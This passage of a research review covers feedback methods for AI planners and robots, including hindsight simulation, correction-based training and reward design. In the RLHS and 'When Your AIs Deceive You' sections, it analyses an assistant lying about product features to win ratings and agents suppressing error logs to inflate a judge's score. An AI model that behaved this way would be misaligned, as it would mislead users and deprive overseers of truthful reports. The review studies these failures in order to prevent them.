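Experience with language models or automatic assistants didn't significantly correlate with how well people judged the plans, so recruiting experienced users may not be enough. The agent's success rates are out of date, but better-written plans from newer models could make flaws even harder to spot.

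### Asking after the consequences are known

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, recommend waiting for the consequences before asking for feedback. They argue that an AI system can distort a judge's predictions. If a shopping assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the customer may rate the assistant highly, then regret the purchase.

Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works as follows:

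1. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy something.
2. A language model simulates the consequence, such as finding out whether the television has the required resolution.
3. A simulated judge compares two of these interactions, knowing how each turned out.
4. The comparisons train the assistant, either through a reward model or directly with DPO.

The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, while Llama-3.1-70B simulated the consequences and acted as the judge. Each of the three tasks (advice on shopping, restaurants and courses) had 10,000 training comparisons. All preference labels were automatic.

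Liang and colleagues measured whether the shopping advice helped by giving each customer a requirement and calculating the customer's true utility. Utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction but pushed true utility below zero, while training on hindsight feedback raised both.

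Two hundred people then tested two trained shopping assistants, with ten people using each assistant in each of ten scenarios. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Those who had bought something could then keep or return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
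| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two assistants almost the same rating at first, even though one gave much worse advice. This supports asking for feedback after the outcome, at least when the AI can mislead the judge about the facts. It doesn't show how well human labels would have trained the assistants, because participants only tested the finished models. The results also cover only ten scenarios, with requirements that the researchers assigned.

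### Simulating the executor

For a planner, hindsight simulation would mean predicting what the executor would do with a plan and showing the judge the predicted result. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation do not encourage deception as long as they are independent of what the assistant says. For example, the simulator can determine whether a television has 8K resolution without using the conversation as input.

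That argument doesn't carry over well to planners. A simulator has to read the plan to predict what the executor will do with it, so its errors can depend on the plan. Training would then favour plans that the simulator overrates. Suppose ten plans all succeed half the time, and the simulator's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the highest estimate will be about 65%, or about 75% with 100 such plans.

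Running the real executor avoids these errors but takes longer and may cause harm if the plan is bad. It also lets the planner exploit the executor, as in the loan experiment. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not be enough for complex tasks with many stages, which are the tasks that most need a planner.

Farquhar and colleagues describe hindsight feedback as a proposal for dealing with one kind of single-step hack, telling users what they want to hear. For much more capable systems, they think it is safer to use advance approval and tackle single-step hacks by other means, such as scalable oversight, because feedback based on consequences can reward multi-step hacks. The experiments don't settle the disagreement, because the assistant in the shopping task could lie about the product but couldn't change it, whereas the MONA tasks let the agent manipulate how its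 later steps were scored.

### When the judge sees only part of the result

Scoring a result is harder when the judge can't see all of it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a judge who sees only a partial record, such as a log, and has to guess the rest. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a run $s$, let $O(s)$ be the part that the judge sees, and let $B(s'\mid O(s))$ be the judge's belief that run $s'$ produced it. To the judge, the run appears to be worth

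$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s').$$

With enough comparisons, an ordinary reward model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, instead of $G$. Training then maximises how good the run appears.

In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. The agent gains 1 point for installing the driver and another 10 for installing CUDA. It loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails, or 6 if it also suppresses the error message. If the log shows only the driver installation, the judge can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure.

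Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a judge who sees the short log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. The judge then values the short log at $0.5\times1+0.5\times(-5)=-2$. A visible failure is worth −4, so hiding it raises the judge's score by 2 points. In a second case, installation succeeds only 10% of the time, and the judge thinks there is a 90% chance of a hidden failure.

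| Agent's choice | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| install CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| install CUDA with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In the first case, training favours hiding errors, although leaving them visible is better. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the agent looks better because the judge overestimates it more. In the second case, the best choice is to stop after the driver, but a suspicious judge would mark that down heavily, so training favours an installation that will probably fail but whose log gives the judge no reason for suspicion. This is overjustification, where the agent gives up true value so that the judge underestimates it less.

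Their main theorem shows that when each state always produces the same observation, this kind of training can go wrong only through deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. A policy that looks best to the judge but isn't truly best must show at least one of these when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The analysis also covers DPO, so training a planner directly on preference labels doesn't avoid the problem.

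If designers know what the judge believes after seeing each log, they can try to recover $G$ by including those beliefs in the reward model. In tests with a simulated judge, this method found the best policy in three of four settings, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. It failed in the first case above, where the trained agent still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so designers can't learn from the labels how much each kind of success is worth.

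An orchestrator could create the same problem by telling its sub-agents to leave errors out of their reports, if the judge sees only those reports. This is an inference, because the example has only one agent. Advance review would help, because the plan would include the instruction to omit errors. It wouldn't help if the sub-agents left out errors without being told to. Catching that would require checking their full records, at least for a sample of runs. Lang and colleagues mention a similar compromise, which combines judgements of partial records with more laborious judgements of complete ones.

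## Corrections and written specifications in place of comparisons

A preference label or score rates plans that the planner has already produced but does not provide a better one. Someone watching a robot can instead replace a bad subgoal with a better one, and someone who knows how a task should be done can write down a rule before training starts.

### Telling the robot what to do instead

In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) used spoken corrections to train the planner of a two-armed robot. About every four seconds, the planner uses recent camera images to choose a short instruction, such as "pick up the sponge". The executor learned to follow instructions by imitating people who operated the robot by remote control and described each movement aloud.

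The corrections work as follows:

1. When the robot makes a mistake, a person says "stop" and then gives an instruction, such as "move to the left".
2. The executor carries out that instruction in place of the planner's.
3. The program stores the instruction with the camera images, including those from the two seconds before the person spoke.
4. After a round of corrections, the program retrains the planner to issue the person's instruction when it sees similar images. It mixes in the original demonstrations and keeps the executor frozen.

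This is imitation, so it needs no reward model. The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics. Shi and colleagues ran 20 trials of each method on each task:

| Task | Result before corrections | Gain while a person corrects | Gain after retraining, with no one correcting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| pack three items into a bag | 0% | 25–50 points | 20–45 points |
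| make trail mix from three ingredients | 20% | 30–45 points | 15–20 points |
| clean 12 sticky sweets off a plate | 60% of sweets removed | 15–25 points | 15–25 points |

The gains are ranges because the researchers measured success at several stages of each task. The paper's introduction describes the live improvement as "from 15% to 50%", which seems to be the range of these gains, not the success rates before and after.

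Retraining used only 292 to 2,028 corrected segments per task, or 4% to 11% of the original data. The original demonstrations already included people recovering from mistakes, but the planner rarely issued recovery instructions until it was retrained on the corrections. Afterwards, it would instruct the executor to open the gripper wider before trying to grasp an object again.

A person correcting the robot live is close to the best possible planner, but even with these corrections the robot's success rate was far from perfect. Shi and colleagues conclude that further improvement must come from a better executor.

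### Corrections that make up for the executor's faults

"Move to the left" is useful only because the gripper has stopped too far to the right, so a perfect executor would never need the correction. The same study shows how much a planner has to allow for its executor. When the researchers replaced the planner with a fixed script of the best instruction sequence they had observed, success fell by up to 30 points. Someone giving idealized-execution feedback would probably have approved that script.

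A better executor could make such corrections obsolete, just as it can make preference labels obsolete (section 5). This may not matter when the planner can observe the fault. A planner that learned to output "move to the left" when the gripper is visibly off-centre should do so less often once the executor lines the gripper up properly.

Corrections given before a mistake are riskier. In the trail mix task, people sometimes adjusted the scoop or the bag before pouring, because the robot couldn't undo a spill. If the executor tilts the scoop 10 degrees too far and people teach the planner to ask for 10 degrees less, an executor without that fault would tilt it 10 degrees too little. Storing the images from before each correction could have a similar effect, since the planner learns to respond before the mistake is visible. Shi and colleagues kept the executor frozen, so they didn't test this.

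Other corrections are about what the person wants. For example, a request for more M&M's is valid whichever executor scoops them. The program stores both kinds in the same way, but a developer could ask people to label each correction by kind, and discard only the first kind after an upgrade.

In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) studied corrections that only compensate for a fault. A person watches one failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window for a small push, which the program adds to the frozen policy's actions.

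After the researchers moved a real robot's base, they wrote one correction per run of ten trials, taking 40 to 80 seconds for each. The corrections raised success at picking and placing familiar objects from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30 in each of two tests. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24 out of 30. Two tasks with several steps stayed at 0 out of 30. The researchers wrote the corrections themselves, so the results may not carry over to ordinary users.

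A corrective push can also do harm when the fault it was meant to fix doesn't occur. Kwon and colleagues replayed a correction on 50 attempts at one simulated task. It made 5 of the 9 failed attempts succeed, but it also made 8 of the 41 successful ones fail.

They also classified the failures of two robot policies on instructions outside their training data. Only 22% to 23% of the failing instructions involved a movement of the wrong size. In the others, the robot misunderstood the instruction, picked the wrong object or abandoned the plan partway through. To fix those failures, a correction would have to change the target or the plan.

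### Which level should learn from a correction

Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *RT-H*, used much smaller subgoals, such as "move arm forward". A single model plays both roles, first choosing the motion and then converting it into actions based on the task and the camera image. A person can type a different motion at any time. The researchers collected 30 successful corrected episodes for each of eight tasks, and tested each method 80 times:

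| Training on corrections | Average success before | Average success after |
|---|---:|---:|
| typed corrections, used to train only the choice of motion | 40% | 63% |
| typed corrections, used to train the choice of motion and the actions | 40% | 49% |
| remote-control corrections, used to train a single-level model | 25% | 13% |

The second row shows why it matters which level learns. A person who types "move arm left" has chosen the motion but hasn't approved the exact actions the executor uses to carry it out. Some of those actions were poor. While closing a jar, for example, the robot sometimes barely moved, and training on its actions made it do so more often.

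Remote-control corrections contain more information, since they specify every movement, yet training on them reduced success. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the movements were too different from the model's usual ones, and that 30 episodes and a single round of correction were not enough. The model also started out weaker, so the two forms of correction weren't compared on equal terms.

Typed corrections have limits too. If a person types "move arm left" and the arm overshoots the bowl, they have to keep correcting it. On one task, success fell after training because the robot kept trying to close a gripper that was already closed. The researchers suspect that the instruction to close the gripper was too common in the corrections.

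*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) gives the person's words to the planner instead of directly to the executor. When someone says "that's not trash", the planner has to infer that the robot should put the bowl back down. People can then say what they want without knowing which instructions the executor can follow.

The planner doesn't learn from these live remarks, however. Its training data came from recordings of people operating the robot, which the researchers divided into short skills, such as picking up lettuce. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, then generated a request that could have led to each skill. A planner trained without these requests ignored remarks such as "this is not trash" and put pickles in sandwiches for people who had asked for none.

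In *Hi Robot*, an evaluator who didn't know which method was running checked whether each instruction suited the request and the scene. The planner's accuracy averaged over 40% higher than GPT-4o's, a general-purpose model. When an expert took the planner's place, the executor performed almost flawlessly. Most failures therefore came from the planner, whereas in *Yell At Your Robot* the executor mainly limited further improvement. Having a person act as the planner helps show which level needs work.

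### Automatic corrections

*CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the person with a frozen vision-language model, called a coach. After every short burst of actions, the coach chooses the next step from a prepared list. The program keeps the successful runs, replaces the coach's instructions with the original task instruction, and trains the robot's policy on the result. The policy then does the whole task without a coach, so the benefit of the corrections doesn't require a separate planner.

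On 18 long simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 47.4% to 59.3% with a coach that received a text description of the scene, and to 56.8% with a coach that saw only camera images. The same amount of extra data from human demonstrations gave 49.4%, and data from the policy's own successes gave 51.9%.

Using the coach without retraining the policy lowered success to 41.9%, even though the camera-only coach rescued 28.7% of the episodes that the policy failed alone. If both figures come from the same runs, about 43% of the episodes that the policy completed alone must have failed with the coach, though some might have failed on a second attempt anyway. Keeping only successful runs removes these failures from the training data, and a person who speaks up only when something is going wrong may cause fewer of them. But Tao and colleagues measured task success, so their results don't show that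 a model would give the corrections a person would want.

### Separate rules for what to do and how to do it

A written specification describes the desired behaviour before the robot acts. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* turns such descriptions into two rewards, one for each level:

- $\tilde r_H(g^-,s,g)$ scores the choice of subgoal $g$ in state $s$ after the previous subgoal $g^-$.
- $\tilde r_L(s,g,a)$ scores the action $a$ that the executor takes while pursuing $g$.

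The planner still has to complete the task, so its full reward for a decision is

$$r_H(g^-,s,g)=r_{\text{opt}}(s,g)+\tilde r_H(g^-,s,g),$$

where $r_{\text{opt}}$ is the expected task reward while the executor pursues $g$. The planner's objective is to maximise the discounted sum of these rewards. The executor's reward similarly adds $\tilde r_L$ to a reward for completing the subgoal.

Suppose a rescue robot has to deliver food and medicine, and the rule is to finish one type before starting the other. It has just delivered food. Fetching more food would earn a task reward of 5, and fetching medicine, which is closer, would earn 6. If $\tilde r_H$ adds 2 for continuing with the same type, the total is 7 for food and 6 for medicine, so the robot should fetch food. A reward that depended only on the current state and action couldn't express this rule unless the state recorded the last delivery.

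The method produces the rewards in four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes several versions of each reward as code. Its prompt contains the rules, a description of the task, the approximate size of the task reward, parts of the environment's code, and the available subgoals or actions.
2. The program rejects code that doesn't compile or that uses unavailable information.
3. It trains an executor with each remaining low-level reward, and keeps the executors that complete enough subgoals.
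4. It trains planners to work with those executors, and keeps the ones that earn enough task reward.

The executor has finished training before the planner starts, which avoids non-stationarity. No person judges the behaviour during training.

The experiments compared this with asking GPT-4o for a single reward based on the state and action. The table shows how many of the resulting policies followed the planner's rule as well as possible:

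| Environment and rule | Task reward only | Single reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| rescue: deliver all of one type before switching | 20.0% | 12.5% | 76.9% |
| household: alternate between apples and eggs | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |
| kitchen: chop ingredients in a given order | 0% | 10.0% | 92.9% |

The first two results are unsurprising, because the single reward had no access to the previous subgoal. The kitchen is a better test, because a single reward could have expressed that rule. But GPT-4o had trouble writing it, because the code had to infer from coordinates which ingredient the robot was chopping.

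The last two columns include only policies that completed the task. The percentages for separate rewards are consistent with 10 of 13 policies in the rescue task and 13 of 14 in the kitchen task. GPT-4o wrote 24 candidates for each task, so over 40% of them must have failed at an earlier step.

Thirty people then watched videos from the rescue and kitchen tasks and rated how well the robot followed the written rules, from 1 to 5. In the rescue task, the robot scored 4.76 on the delivery rule with separate rewards, compared with 2.42 with a single reward. In the kitchen task, it scored 4.47 with separate rewards and 1.70 with a single reward. Ratings were similar for a rule about avoiding dangerous areas, which a single reward could express more easily. The participants judged only the finished policies, against rules that the researchers had chosen.

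A rule like this doesn't depend on the executor the way "move to the left" does, but it doesn't specify how much task reward the person would give up to follow it. In the rescue example, a bonus of 2 outweighs a lead of 1 for medicine, but not a lead of 3. GPT-4o has the rough size of the task reward, but its estimate of how much the person values the rule is a guess. A few comparisons between plans that follow the rule and plans that finish sooner could help set the bonus.

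### Why shaping can't add a preference

A language model can also supply a reward by scoring how much progress each state represents. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use those scores for potential-based shaping, the technique that S3 used to discourage unpredictable subgoals (section 4). If $\Phi(s)$ is the score of state $s$, the extra reward for moving to state $s'$ is

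$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, the scores in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^tF(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

For example, with $\gamma=0.9$, two routes that start at a score of 0.2 and end at 0 both total −0.2, even if one passes through a state that scores 0.8 and the other through a state that scores 0.1. After discounting, the first route earns 0.52 and then loses 0.72, while the second loses 0.11 and then 0.09.

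Optimal behaviour stays the same if the score depends only on the state, the shaping uses the task's own discount $\gamma$, and the final term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ disappears. In an endless task, this term disappears if the scores are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. In a task that ends, the designer has to set the score of every final state to zero.

The language model's scores can then be completely wrong without changing which policy is best. For the same reason, they can't add a new human preference to the objective. Suppose a robot earns 10 for carrying a drink across a rug and 9 for going around it, but its owner prefers that it go around. High scores for states beside the rug might lead the robot to try going around first, but they add the same total to both routes, so crossing the rug still earns 1 more. A separate bonus of 2 for going around would make that the best route. Shaping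 can help a planner learn a preference already in its reward, but it would also preserve any mistakes in that reward.

An agent that uses subgoals can easily lose this guarantee. Hounwanou and colleagues score each state against the current subgoal, using $\gamma\Phi(s',g)-\Phi(s,g)$. When the subgoal changes from $g$ to $g'$, the next step starts from $\Phi(s',g')$, so the scores no longer cancel. With $\gamma=0.9$, if the state scores 1 for the subgoal just finished and 0.1 for the next one, a bonus of $0.9\times(1-0.1)=0.81$ remains. Their proof doesn't account for this bonus, which rewards the agent for finishing subgoals whether or not they help with the task. In their test of a language-model planner on 20 tasks, an average of 5.3 of the 8 subgoals in each plan matched nothing in the reference plan.

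If the first term uses the new subgoal, as in $\gamma\Phi(s',g')-\Phi(s,g)$, the intermediate terms cancel. But the total still includes $-\Phi(s_0,g_0)$, which depends on the first subgoal the planner chooses. Scoring each state against the final goal alone is simpler for training a planner.

Hounwanou and colleagues checked their result on a three-state problem, where the best policy stayed the same under all four sets of scores. That problem had no subgoal changes, so it couldn't reveal the extra bonus. None of their experiments used human feedback.

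### What each kind of input supplies

If there are no ties, a comparison between two subgoals supplies at most 1 bit of information. The bag-packing dataset in *Yell At Your Robot* contains 1,054 different instructions, so choosing one as a correction could supply up to 10 bits. The real figure is lower, because some instructions are much more common than others.

| Input | What the planner can learn | What remains unknown | Human effort |
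|---|---|---|---|
| comparison | which of two plans is better and, from many labels, by how much | whether a third plan would be better than both | a short judgement for each pair |
| correction | a better subgoal for one situation | how much better it is, and whether the fault lay with the plan or the executor | watching the robot and stepping in when needed |
| specification | a rule for every situation it covers | how much the rule matters compared with the task | writing each rule once and checking the resulting behaviour |

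Which method takes the least human effort depends on how often people have to repeat the work. Bougie and Ichise's annotators took 1.6 seconds to compare two subgoals, but a training run could need thousands of comparisons. Corrections need fewer examples, but someone has to watch the robot even while it does well. A specification takes little time to write only if the person can foresee what should matter.

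A person who watched plan A from section 2 fail might tell the planner to choose plan B instead. Like a preference label, that advice goes out of date if A's success rate rises to 80% (section 5). A written rule to choose the more reliable plan would then be wrong too, because A would be worth more even though B would still succeed more often.
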